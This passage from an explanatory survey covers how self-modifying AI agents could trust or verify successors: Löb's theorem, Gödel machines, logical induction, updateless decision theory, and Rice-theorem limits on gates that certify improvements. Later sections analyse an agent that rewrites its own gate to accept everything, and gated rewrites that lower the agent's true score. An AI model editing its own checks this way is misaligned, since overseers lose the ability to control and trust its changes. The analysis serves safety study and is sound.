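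Comparisons of expected utility do not obviously have the required form, because they involve infinite sums. Fallenstein and Soares address this with discounting. They stop the sum for the new action at some step and give every later step the maximum score. The new action is at least as good as the fallback if, for every stopping point, this total is at least as high as the fallback's score up to any step. Discounting shrinks the allowance for later steps towards zero as the stopping point moves later, so the test becomes strict. The method requires utilities and discount factors that a computer can calculate exactly, and it does not help with goals that no such check can capture.

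### Parametric polymorphism

Another of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's proposals, parametric polymorphism, lets every version of the agent use the same system. The system contains a symbol $\kappa$ for a whole number whose value it does not specify. It also has a weakened axiom of trust:

$$\kappa > 0 \to \big(\Box\varphi(\kappa) \to \varphi(\kappa - 1)\big).$$

Here $\Box$ means provable in this same system. If the system proves that a statement holds for $\kappa$, the axiom guarantees it only for $\kappa - 1$.

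Suppose the coding agent acts only when it can prove that the repository will survive the next $\kappa$ steps, and its proposed successor follows the same rule. If $\kappa$ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If $\kappa$ is positive, the agent can conclude from the successor's proofs that the repository will survive $\kappa - 1$ steps after the handover. The handover takes one step, which the agent can check directly. Together these cover all $\kappa$ steps, so the agent can approve the successor, and the successor can approve its own successor in the same way.

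We can show by induction that this is consistent. When $\kappa$ stands for 0, the new axiom requires nothing. One can show that if the axioms are true when $\kappa$ stands for $n$, they are also true when it stands for $n + 1$, so they are true for any whole number. An engineer who reads $\kappa$ as a million can conclude that the repository will survive for a million steps, provided the agent's other axioms are true.

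The agent itself cannot draw this conclusion. Since the axioms are true when $\kappa$ stands for 0, the agent cannot prove that $\kappa$ is positive, so trusting its successor gives it no guarantee for even five steps. It is also unclear what the agent's beliefs about $\kappa$ would mean, since $\kappa$ does not stand for anything in its environment. The engineer can be confident in the agent only because the engineer is outside the system and trusts that system more than the agent can.

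### Reflection in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar implemented a related idea in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in a formal system called higher-order logic. In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), they gave HOL4 a principle of the form "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$".

Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the proof adds an assumption that the original logic cannot prove, namely that a certain kind of very large infinite set exists. This assumption makes it possible to construct a model of the logic, a mathematical structure in which all its axioms, and therefore everything it proves, are true. The proof also has to ensure that $\varphi$ means the same inside the model as outside it.

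This approach requires an extra assumption, and without further assumptions the enlarged system cannot justify trust in itself, so a successor that uses it has the same problem. Fallenstein and Kumar also describe an extension for programs that replace themselves, called model polymorphism, but it assumes an endless hierarchy of such sets. Their work shows that a computer can carry out this kind of reasoning, but does not provide a self-modifying agent that uses it.

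A theorem prover can help show that a successor will satisfy a formal requirement, but somebody still has to choose the requirement, and the prover does not determine which actions are safe. *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) reports Kumar's view that "safe" has a meaning only in relation to the values of a system's users and beneficiaries.

Much of this research took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, describes the solutions then available as "by no means satisfactory", even though they solved the two standard test problems, the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Because they solved both, it was harder to see what was wrong with them, and researchers needed new problems on which the solutions would fail.

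### Whether the obstacle affects the Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine considering rewriting itself as another Gödel machine with the same axioms cannot prove that those axioms are consistent. It therefore cannot rule out that its successor will find a "proof" in favour of a disastrous rewrite. It could restrict itself to successors with weaker axioms, but the axioms would then weaken with each rewrite, and only a finite number of rewrites would be possible.

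They also point out a difficulty in assessing the option of continuing without switching. A target theorem states that switching is strictly better than continuing, but a machine that continues will keep searching for proofs with the same axioms. If those axioms were inconsistent, it could accept any rewrite, including, by luck, the best possible one. The machine cannot rule this out either, so it cannot prove that switching now is better.

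Schmidhuber had already considered whether later rewrites might be destructive. He answered that a target theorem takes into account all the later rewrites that the present one will lead to, so a machine that has proved switching is better needs no separate argument about its successor's successors.

Schmidhuber describes what follows once the machine has a proof, while Fallenstein and Soares argue that it often will not get one. His theorem still holds if they are right, but it may apply to very few rewrites.

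A Gödel machine can justify some rewrites of its own code without trusting its axioms to be consistent. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine can earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial program begins with a long unrewarded set-up phase. Suppose each press earns 1 point and 1,000 steps remain. Pressing from now on earns 1,000 points, while waiting even one step leaves at most 999, whatever the proof searcher might find later. The machine can therefore prove that it should switch to pressing the lever now. The new program only has to press the lever, so it doesn't need a proof searcher.

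Another of his examples is harder to defend. He suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But a faster searcher also reaches later rewrites sooner, which is an advantage only if those rewrites are good. To prove that they will be good, the machine needs the kind of trust that Löb's theorem rules out. So the obstacle is most serious for the rewrites that matter most to a self-improving machine, those that leave a successor which goes on improving itself by the same method.

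### Acting only on proof

All these designs assume that an agent should not change itself until it has a proof. This is reasonable if the fallback is safe. Fallenstein and Soares suggest starting with "do nothing", which is unlikely to destroy the world. But if attackers are already exploiting a security hole in the coding agent's own software, leaving the software unchanged could be the worst option, and the agent might not be able to prove that a patch is justified before the damage is done.

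Schmidhuber discusses a milder case, in which a machine's fridge is empty at 8 pm and the shops close at 8:30. He argues that the machine only has to prove that setting off now is no worse than staying at home. It does not have to prove which route to the supermarket is best, and it can work out the details later. This proof is easier, but the machine still has to find it within half an hour, from axioms that describe shops, streets and its own hardware.

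Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that formal logic is not a good tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but they expect self-improving systems to use it when they need very high confidence in a property of a successor's code. For example, a gate could require a proof that a rewrite never opens a network connection, and use tests to check whether the rewrite fixes more bugs. The abstract of *Vingean Reflection*, which appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), also concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but defends proofs as the best formal model then available of how an agent could reason abstractly about a successor.

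The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaces the proof with a benchmark score. An agent could instead keep a formal theory of trust but give up certainty. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would approve successors of their own kind.

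## Trusting a successor without proof

An agent that reasons with probabilities can approve a successor that might make mistakes. Suppose the coding agent has two patches for a bug. One is worth 1 point and the other 0.4, but the agent has no idea which is which. If it picks one now, it expects 0.7 points. If it installs a successor whose tests identify the better patch 90% of the time, it expects $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.94$. The agent therefore has a good reason to install the successor, even though it doesn't know which patch the successor will choose and cannot prove that the choice will be right.

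An agent that acts only on proof must show that whatever its successor proves is true, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to showing this. A probabilistic agent only needs to expect its successor to choose well on average. Its difficulty is estimating the probability that the successor will choose well, such as 90%, without running it.

Standard probability theory doesn't explain how an agent can trust a successor without proof, because it assigns a probability of 1 to every logical truth, including truths about what a given program will output on a given input. An agent that met this standard, known as logical omniscience, would already know what its successor would output on any input.

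### Beliefs about unfinished calculations

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, someone who has not calculated the millionth digit of π might give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 0.1.

The method treats probabilities as prices in a market. Simple programs, the traders, buy and sell bets that pay 1 if a statement turns out to be true. The prices must not let any efficient trader make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. For example, if the market kept pricing "the next digit is 7" at 0.2, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling that bet.

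Logical induction requires only that the agent not be easy to exploit. The classical standard is stricter, since it forbids any set of bets that guarantees a loss. Demski and colleagues explain that the classical standard assumes the bookmaker knows no more than the agent, which is hard to make precise when some conclusions take longer to work out than others.

One consequence is a modest form of self-trust. In the long run, a logical inductor's estimate of a quantity matches its prediction of its later estimate, although its early estimates can be almost anything.

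An early tiling result uses this property. An agent chooses 0 or 1 at every step, forever, and knows a formula for the utility of each endless sequence of choices. Later choices matter less and less, so the proof rescales the stakes at each step to keep them from shrinking to zero. The agent considers letting another program make its next few choices. For any efficient program that chooses without looking at its surroundings, the estimated benefit of doing this eventually falls to zero or below.

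The proof assumes that the agent comes to expect as much from "whatever I choose" as from its best particular option, even after the other program has made some of its choices. It appeared as an informal write-up without peer review, and its author lists several difficulties:

- The agent must be able to work out in advance what the other program will do. The result therefore doesn't cover a successor that reacts to its environment or is as capable as the agent.
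- The handover can last only a fixed number of steps. The proof extends trust one step at a time, and each step adds an error that takes time to fade. If the number of steps also grows, new errors may arrive before the old ones have gone.
- The formula takes the agent's choices as direct inputs, so the environment cannot contain anything that predicts them. The agent could instead estimate its utility given that a certain sequence occurs, but a sequence of 20 choices might have a probability of one in a million. Dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any error.
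- An agent that forgets its past choices may later judge its options differently from how it judges them now.
- Agents get no feedback from actions they never take, and rewriting one's own source code is likely to be one of these.

### Updateless decisions

Models that leave out predictors omit an important reason for self-modification. In counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov, a being called Omega predicts the agent perfectly and tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads.

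Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 10 = 45$ dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that updates its beliefs refuses. Before the toss, this agent would want to rewrite itself into one that pays. This incentive never arises in Everitt and colleagues' model, because the environment there responds only to what the agent actually does.

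Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the need for the rewrite. It asks which response the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. In symbols, the agent's policy $\pi^*$ responds to an observation $o$ with

$$\pi^*(o) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big),$$

which is the available action $a$ with the highest expected utility $u$. The beliefs $p$ are the ones the agent had before any observation, and $o$ includes the agent's memory. In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent pays.

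This first version, UDT 1.0, can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, then presses again, knowing this is the second press. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press is green with probability $q$, its expected payoff is $10q$ for green and $5(1-q)$ for red, so it presses red if $q$ is below one third.

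Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, avoids this by choosing the whole policy at once. Assuming that only outward behaviour affects utility, Demski and colleagues easily prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because an equally good policy can behave the same way without self-modification. But they find this unsatisfying, because the agent never has to trust a decision it has not yet made. A real agent also can't plan its response to every possible situation in advance.

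### The theorem and its assumptions

Their main theorem is therefore about UDT 1.0. Let $a_m$ be an action, available after observation $o$, that changes how the agent will respond to another observation $o'$. Let $N$ be the set of ordinary actions available after $o$, which change nothing in the agent. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a_m\big) \le \max_{a \in N} \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big).$$

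In words, the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to its best ordinary one. It may still be indifferent between them.

To state the assumptions, we write $w(a,b)$ for the expected utility if the agent responds to $o$ with $a$ and to $o'$ with $b$. We also need two descriptions the agent can use without knowing which action they pick out. Let $\beta$ be "the response to $o'$ in the best pair of responses", and let $\beta_1$ be "the best response to $o'$ considered by itself". Slightly simplified, there are five assumptions:

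1. **Limited self-modification.** The action $a_m$ changes exactly one entry in the policy, setting $\pi^*(o') = b_m$ with $o' \ne o$, and $b_m$ is an ordinary action.
2. **Fine-grained fairness.** Let $\hat a_m$ be an ordinary action that looks the same as $a_m$ from outside, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits. Then $\mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a_m) = w(\hat a_m, b_m)$. Forcing a later response is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it and then responding that way anyway.
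3. **Faith in joint argmax.** The agent expects at least as much from following the description $\beta$ as from the best particular pair: $\max_{a \in N} \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a \wedge \pi^*(o') = \beta) \ge \max_{a \in N,\, b} w(a,b)$.
4. **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that both descriptions pick out the same action: $p(\beta = \beta_1) = 1$. This excludes problems like the one with the buttons.
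5. **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0: $p(\pi^*(o') = \beta_1) = 1$. It doesn't have to know which action this will be.

In the proof, the first two assumptions imply that the self-modifying action is worth $w(\hat a_m, b_m)$, which cannot exceed the value of the best pair. By the third, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action combined with following $\beta$. The fourth lets us replace $\beta$ with $\beta_1$. By the fifth, the agent will follow $\beta_1$ anyway, so the condition of following it adds nothing, and the self-modifying action is worth no more than the best ordinary action.

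Adding a third option to the first press in the button game, "press green and lock in green for the second press", shows how strong the assumptions are. By fairness, this option is worth $10. If the agent is 90% sure that it will press green the second time, pressing green without the lock is worth $9, so it prefers the lock. The theorem rules out this preference only because its assumptions make the agent certain that it will press green the second time.

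Like the theorem about realistic agents, this one describes an agent that has nothing to gain from changing itself. It also covers only very small changes. A single edit to the coding agent's program could change its response to millions of histories, which would violate the first assumption. Demski and colleagues expect that this restriction can be loosened a lot but not removed, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change.

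*Understanding Trust* describes its results as "mathematical sketches". It appeared in the proceedings of ILIAD, a conference on AI alignment, but its peer review was probably light. The organisers report in *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) that they assigned reviews for the first issue, which presumably included the paper, at random among the people who submitted work, so reviewers often assessed papers outside their expertise.

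### Errors that vanish on average

Demski and colleagues consider faith in joint argmax too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Suppose the coding agent values patch A at 0.7 and patch B at 0.3, but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it will compare them incorrectly and pick B. It then values "whichever patch I pick" at $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$. Since this is less than 0.7, the assumption fails, and the agent would rather lock in patch A now.

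*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned draft from 2026, allows for such errors. If the third assumption fails by at most $\varepsilon$, the self-modifying action can beat the best ordinary one by at most $\varepsilon$, because the proof uses the assumption only once. In the patch example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.08.

The draft then considers an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from its rewards. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the error in round $t$, the draft argues that

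$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t \to 0 \quad \text{as } T \to \infty.$$

It treats errors in the fourth and fifth assumptions similarly, so the agent's preference for self-modification also vanishes on average.

A guarantee that the average error approaches zero is weak when changes cannot be undone. Suppose the error is 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later perfect square, and zero in all other rounds. After a million rounds there have been 1,000 errors and the average is 0.001, but the error in round 1,000,000 is as large as the first. An agent could make a permanent change to itself in any one of those 1,000 rounds.

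The draft needs a further condition. In one version, supposing a different response to one observation must not change what the agent expects of its response to the other. A weaker version drops this requirement, but the agent may then settle for a suboptimal policy.

In a third version, the agent instead commits to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. For the coding agent, these combinations would include deleting the repository. The proof also assumes that the average reward for each combination stays the same, but deleting the repository would probably change some of those averages.

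Under the fairness assumption, the agent can learn what an irreversible self-modification is worth without making it, by acting as if it had. But if the assumption is false, an agent that learns only in this way will never discover that.

Demski's second paper on tiling, *Communication & Trust*, is a manuscript from September 2025. *Tiling Without Omniscience* suggests that the manuscript's communication mechanism might help when a successor forms its beliefs with its own logical inductor, a case the draft does not cover.

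A deeper problem with UDT itself is that, according to LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, it "in some senses, does not learn", because it always judges actions by its initial beliefs. A logical inductor's initial beliefs are nearly arbitrary, so they are a poor basis for lifelong commitments.

Demski and colleagues hope that a suitable UDT agent would act as if it had updated whenever that helps. In their example, Omega tosses a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely, and first shows the agent some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should pay only if the probability of heads is below $10/11$. After ten heads in a row that probability is $11/12$, so the agent should refuse. But if Omega averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the evidence and pay. Nobody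 has yet worked out how to get the same behaviour from an agent that learns by thinking for longer.

### Whether the world is fair

Fairness, like Everitt and colleagues' modification independence, means that the environment responds only to what an agent does, not to the computation behind it. A fair environment may penalise an agent for walking east, since it could have walked another way, but not for being written in C++. Demski and colleagues argue that any tiling theorem needs such an assumption, because otherwise the environment could punish agents that tile.

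Human oversight easily breaks the assumption. Suppose the coding agent's owners give network access only to agents whose programs they can inspect. An agent with an unreadable program would then gain from rewriting itself, even if its behavior stayed the same. The theorem therefore applies least well when people examine an agent's internals, as they would want to do with a powerful agent.

The assumption can also fail when nobody looks inside the agent. Under UDT, an agent's choice is evidence about other agents who reason in a similar way, and its later choices may be evidence about different agents than its earlier choices were.

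Suppose the coding agent's successor can share a tool with another company's agent, which faces the same choice. An agent loses 1 point by sharing its tool and gains 3 by receiving the other's, and neither can see what the other does. The two are so similar that they make the same choice with probability 0.9. For the successor, sharing is worth $0.9 \times 3 - 1 = 1.7$ and refusing is worth $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$, so it will share.

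The present coding agent has an older design, and its choices are not evidence about what the other company's agent will do. It expects its successor to share, and therefore expects the other agent to share with probability 0.9. That probability stays the same if it builds its successor to refuse, so forced refusal is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$. Letting the successor share is worth only 1.7, so the present agent modifies it to refuse. Fine-grained fairness requires forced refusal to be worth the same as the successor's own refusal, which is only 0.3.

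In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Lukas Finnveden asks what would replace an agent that follows evidential decision theory, which treats its choices as evidence but updates its beliefs. He argues that the replacement would try to benefit agents whose choices were correlated with the original agent's when it modified itself, but would not cooperate in the same way with agents that resemble only the replacement.

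Finnveden raised the objection to UDT in the discussion of Demski's essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, when a tiling theorem for UDT was still a conjecture. Demski replied that tiling always depends on assumptions, so the question is which assumptions a design needs in order to tile. In his view, an early self-modification and a later choice differ in how the agent computes its policy, and in a fair environment that difference does not affect the outcome.

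Finnveden agreed that such an assumption would probably defeat his counterexample, but said he would not want to rely on it in practice. He gave the example of a person who programs an early AI to take some action, and a superintelligence that decides a thousand years later whether to take it. The person's choice is probably correlated mostly with other people's choices, and the superintelligence's with those of other superintelligences. Finnveden's objection seems right when the successor is very different from the agent that built it, which is also when people would most want a theorem about trust.

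Demski treats theorems with such assumptions as sanity checks that a decision theory behaves sensibly in easy cases. When the assumptions fail, he would be satisfied if UDT still chose a reasonable successor.

### Tiling as a test of decision theories

Demski and colleagues also use tiling to judge decision theories. They consider a theory inconsistent, in a sense, if it advises an agent to switch to a different theory. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, fails this test in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a predictor has put money in one of two boxes only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Since the agent's choice can't change whether the money is there, the theory recommends taking both boxes. Before the prediction, however, it would recommend becoming an agent that takes only one.

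Demski supports the test by comparing agents to animals. The parts of an animal mostly serve a common purpose, and he thinks an agent's decisions should likewise not work against each other. An agent that wants to stop its later self from following its own decision theory is in conflict with itself.

The test's result depends on which environments we include. If environments may punish an agent for how it thinks, every theory can fail. If they cannot contain predictors or similar agents, even an agent that updates can pass, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does. The test favours UDT only between these extremes. Demski also allows that an agent might reasonably refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging if it cares about the world it is actually in rather than one where the coin landed differently.

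The main safety limitation, as with realistic agents, is that an agent can pass the test without having good goals, because the utility function $u$ can be anything. An agent whose utility is always 1, for example, never strictly prefers one action to another, so it passes without any of the five assumptions.

Demski and colleagues ask whether desirable properties would last once designers had built them in. In their sense, an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other given the chance. They also apply this idea to people. People can justifiably trust an AI system if they would have no reason to wish its decisions were different, and a corrigible system trusts people enough not to interfere when they try to change it. The theorem covers neither relationship, because it compares decisions that share the same utility function and initial beliefs.

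Demski has since moved towards the first of these problems. His profile for the research training programme MATS describes a model with two logical inductors that update their beliefs, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing AI progress. The aim is to find out when one should trust the other.

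## Whether a program can certify an improvement

Engineers who install a gate need a program that can tell whether a rewrite makes the coding agent better, which is a more basic problem than whether an agent would trust its successor. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, limits what any such program can do.

### Rice's theorem

Every program $p$ computes a function $\varphi_p$, which gives the program's output for each input on which it halts. Henry Rice proved that if at least one program's function has a property and at least one other program's function lacks it, then no program that always halts can correctly tell, for every program, whether its function has the property. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) gives the example of checking whether a strange-looking program is a correct C++ syntax checker.

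The theorem follows from the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program outputs 1 on input 0. To find out whether some program $M$ halts, we could write a new program that runs $M$ and then outputs 1. The new program outputs 1 exactly when $M$ halts, so we could use the checker to solve the halting problem. Similar constructions work for other properties.

Rice's theorem covers only what a program does. Properties of its text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, are easy to check.

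### Why no gate is both sound and complete

Moser and colleagues use a very simple score. Let $J(p) = 1$ if $p$ halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and let $J(p) = 0$ otherwise. For the coding agent, input 0 could be a bug report and output 1 a correct fix. Their first theorem is that no gate $V$ that always halts can satisfy

$$V(p,q) = 1 \iff J(q) > J(p)$$

for all programs $p$ and $q$. In other words, no such gate is both sound and complete.

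The proof is by contradiction. Suppose $V$ is such a gate, and let $p$ be a program that outputs 0 on input 0, so $J(p) = 0$. We want a program $q$ that does the opposite of what the gate expects:

$$\varphi_q(0) = 1 - V(p,q).$$

This definition of $q$ refers to $q$ itself, but Kleene's recursion theorem shows that such a program exists. According to this theorem, if a computable function $f$ turns every program into another program, then some program $e$ behaves exactly like $f(e)$. Here, $f(e)$ is the program that runs the gate on $p$ and $e$, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. The program that behaves like its own transformed version is our $q$. There are two cases:

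1. If $V(p,q) = 1$, then $q$ outputs 0 and $J(q) = 0$. The gate has accepted a program that is no better than $p$, so it is not sound.
2. If $V(p,q) = 0$, then $q$ outputs 1 and $J(q) = 1 > J(p)$. The gate has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete.

Both cases contradict the assumption, so $V$ cannot exist. The proof requires that the gate always halt. If the gate ran forever on $p$ and $q$, then $q$ would also run forever and score 0, so not accepting $q$ would be correct.

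The same argument works for any score that depends only on $\varphi_p$ and ranks some program above another, such as the success rate on a benchmark. It doesn't automatically cover scores that also depend on speed, because two programs can compute the same function at different speeds.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, because once we fix $p$, "better than $p$" is a property of what $q$ does. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits a 2012 work by Wiedermann with applying Rice's theorem to improvements, and notes that such limits do not rule out self-improvement. Moser and colleagues' proof adds an explicit example of a rewrite that defeats the gate, which lets them extend the result to search.

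### Searching and tossing coins

A gate that searches for improvements has an easier task because it doesn't have to classify every rewrite correctly. It receives the current agent $p$ and the code of a program that lists proposals. If the list contains any improvements, the gate must return one. Otherwise it may return "none", but it must never return a program that is not an improvement.

Moser and colleagues show that this is impossible too. They construct a list consisting of a program $q$ followed by copies of $p$, where $J(p) = 0$. On input 0, $q$ runs the search on this same list and outputs 0 if the search returns $q$, and 1 otherwise. If the search returns $q$, then $q$ is not an improvement. If the search returns a copy of $p$ or "none", then $q$ was an improvement and the search failed to find it. The recursion theorem again guarantees that such a list exists.

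Letting the gate toss coins does not help either. Suppose such a gate always halts, and its verdict on any pair of programs is wrong with probability at most 1/3. A program without coins could run the gate on every possible sequence of tosses (1,024 sequences for ten tosses) and count how many lead it to accept. The gate accepts a true improvement on at least two thirds of the sequences and any other rewrite on at most one third. A program that accepts whenever the gate accepts on at least half of the sequences would therefore always be right, which the first theorem rules out.

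A committee of automated reviewers has the same limit, because one program could simulate the whole committee. A gate that consults a person is not a program in this sense, so the theorems do not apply to it, but this doesn't imply that people would judge every rewrite correctly.

### What a gate can still guarantee

Each guarantee is easy to get alone: rejecting every rewrite is sound, and accepting every rewrite is complete.

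However, any sound gate that always halts misses infinitely many improvements. If it missed only a thousand, engineers could give it a list of those exceptions, and it would then be both sound and complete. Valmari makes a similar argument about programs that test for halting. He adds that no single case is hard for every tester, because someone could build the right answer for it into a new tester. Engineers can likewise repair a gate for any particular rewrite, but it will still miss infinitely many others.

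A gate could instead require a proof that $J(q) > J(p)$, as the Gödel machine does. The gate can always check a finished proof, and it is sound if the formal system proves only true statements. Moser and colleagues point out that such a gate still misses infinitely many improvements, even with unlimited time to search for proofs.

To see why, suppose every improvement had a proof. Let $q$ be a program that outputs 1 on input 0. To find out whether some program $p$ also outputs 1 on input 0, we could run $p$ while searching all possible proofs for one that $J(q) > J(p)$. Either $p$ would output 1 or we would find the proof, so we would always get an answer. But Rice's theorem shows that no program can answer this question for every $p$. The argument still works if a finite number of improvements lack proofs, because we could list them in advance.

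The obstacle is proving that the old agent fails, since running $q$ is enough to confirm that it fixes the bug. A gate with a weaker standard could require each proposal to state how many steps $q$ needs, then run $q$ for that many steps and accept it if it fixes the bug. Such a gate could approve every improvement and would never make the agent worse, but it would also accept rewrites that change nothing.

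This works only because the score has two values. Suppose there are two bugs and $q$ fixes exactly one. The gate should accept $q$ if $p$ fixes neither bug and reject $q$ if $p$ fixes both, but there may be no proof that $p$ fixes neither.

### Limits on time and proposals

Both guarantees hold again if the gate only has to evaluate what happens within fixed limits. Let $J_T(p) = 1$ if $p$ outputs 1 on input 0 within $T$ steps, and 0 otherwise. The gate considers at most $B$ proposals and allows at most $T_E$ steps to produce each one. It calculates the bounded score $J_T$ of the current agent and then of each proposal, and returns the first proposal with a higher score.

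This procedure always halts, and any proposal it returns raises the bounded score. If all $B$ proposals arrive in time and at least one raises the bounded score, the procedure finds one that does. When $T$ and $T_E$ are both one million and $B$ is 100, it simulates at most 201 million steps.

The self-referential program is no longer a problem. The program $q$ would have to run the gate to do the opposite of what the gate predicts, and this takes more than $T$ steps because the gate itself runs candidates for up to $T$ steps. So $q$ cannot finish in time, its bounded score is 0, and the gate correctly rejects it.

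The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance. If the agent interacts with an environment, Moser and colleagues also assume finitely many actions and observations, and that all rewards and probabilities are fractions the gate can calculate. The gate can then, in principle, calculate the agent's expected reward exactly, but with ten possible observations at each step, a test of 20 steps could involve $10^{20}$ histories.

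### How the true score can fall

A gate that is always right about the bounded score can still approve a series of harmful rewrites. In Moser and colleagues' construction, an agent has to solve several tasks, and the gate counts only those it solves within the time limit. With six tasks, the first version solves all of them, but always too late. Each rewrite makes the agent fast enough on one task and makes it fail another:

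| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_0$ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| $p_1$ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| $p_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $p_3$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three rewrites because each one raises the bounded score, but the true score, which ignores the time limit, falls from 6 to 3. The gate counts a task the agent solves too late as a failure, so it can't detect the loss when the agent stops solving that task. The true score falls even though none of the four programs contains a copy of the gate or refers to itself, and nobody is trying to deceive the gate.

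Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the limit fixed in each round for speed, but occasionally re-evaluating with a larger one. In their construction, a slow solution takes slightly longer than $T$ steps, so a limit a little above $2T$ would reveal the losses. Engineers would also need to keep the earlier versions, because they can recognize the final version's score of 3 as a decline only by comparing it with the original's 6. Re-evaluation would still miss the loss of any abilities that take longer than the larger limit.

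### When the system can rewrite the gate

A sound gate guarantees that every accepted rewrite improves the agent, provided the same gate checks all of them. Suppose the coding agent can edit the gate, and a rewrite fixes one more bug but also replaces the gate with one that accepts everything. If $J$ counts only the bugs that the new version fixes, this rewrite is an improvement, and a complete gate has to accept it. The new gate would then accept any later rewrite, including one that makes the agent worse.

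Engineers could require the new gate to be sound as well, but no program can check this in every case. Rice's theorem rules it out because soundness is a property of what a program does, and some gates have it while others don't. Engineers could instead require the gate's text to stay the same, which is easy to check. But then the agent couldn't improve the gate, and a rewrite could still leave the file unchanged and stop running it.

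Rewriting the gate doesn't avoid the first theorem either. The theorem applies to each new gate, as long as that gate is a program that always halts.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers a rule $\Phi$ that turns each program $x$ into its next version, $\Phi(x)$. For certain rules and safety properties, the paper proves that no program can tell, for every $x$, whether $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ are both safe or both unsafe, as opposed to one of each. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status.

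Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that no program can tell in advance whether a system known to be safe will stay safe, unless the system's behaviour has stopped changing, but this does not follow. In the paper's own example, "safe" means halting on every input, and the rule turns every program into one that halts on at most one input. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so a checker that always outputs "it will not stay safe" is correct.

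### Perrier's argument for something outside

Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that self-modification always needs something outside the modifying operation. Perrier calls this a supplement, borrowing the term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. If a system can modify the supplement too, nothing in the system fixes what counts as the same system over time.

Perrier represents the system's possible states as the basis of a vector space and uses three linear operators on that space. $U$ updates the system, $D$ represents the tests that distinguish the system's features, and $R$ produces the system's description of itself. The commutator $[U,X] = UX - XU$ is zero if it doesn't matter whether we apply $U$ or $X$ first. A supplement for $U$ is any operator $X$ with $[U,X] = 0$.

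The system stays the same in some respect only if the operators preserve a projector $\Pi$. A projector satisfies $\Pi^2 = \Pi$ and picks out the configurations with a certain property. Here $\Pi$ cannot be the zero operator, which picks out nothing, or the identity operator, which picks out everything.

Perrier's main theorem assumes that $R$ is a combination of sums and products of $D$ and operators that commute with $U$. It follows that

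$$[U,R] = \sum_j A_j\,[U,D]\,B_j$$

for some operators $A_j$ and $B_j$. This comes from a product rule, $[U,XY] = [U,X]Y + X[U,Y]$. If the update interferes with the tests, it therefore also interferes with the self-description, unless the terms happen to cancel. A second result is that any projector that commutes with both $U$ and $D$ must also commute with $[U,D]$. Perrier concludes that when a system can modify its own tests, no projector commutes with all three operators.

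The algebra does not support this conclusion. Suppose the coding agent has four possible states, because its rule against deleting repositories is on or off and it uses test suite A or B. The update $U$ switches the test suite and leaves the rule unchanged. The operator $D$ keeps states with suite A and sends the others to zero, and $R$ equals $D$, which the theorem allows.

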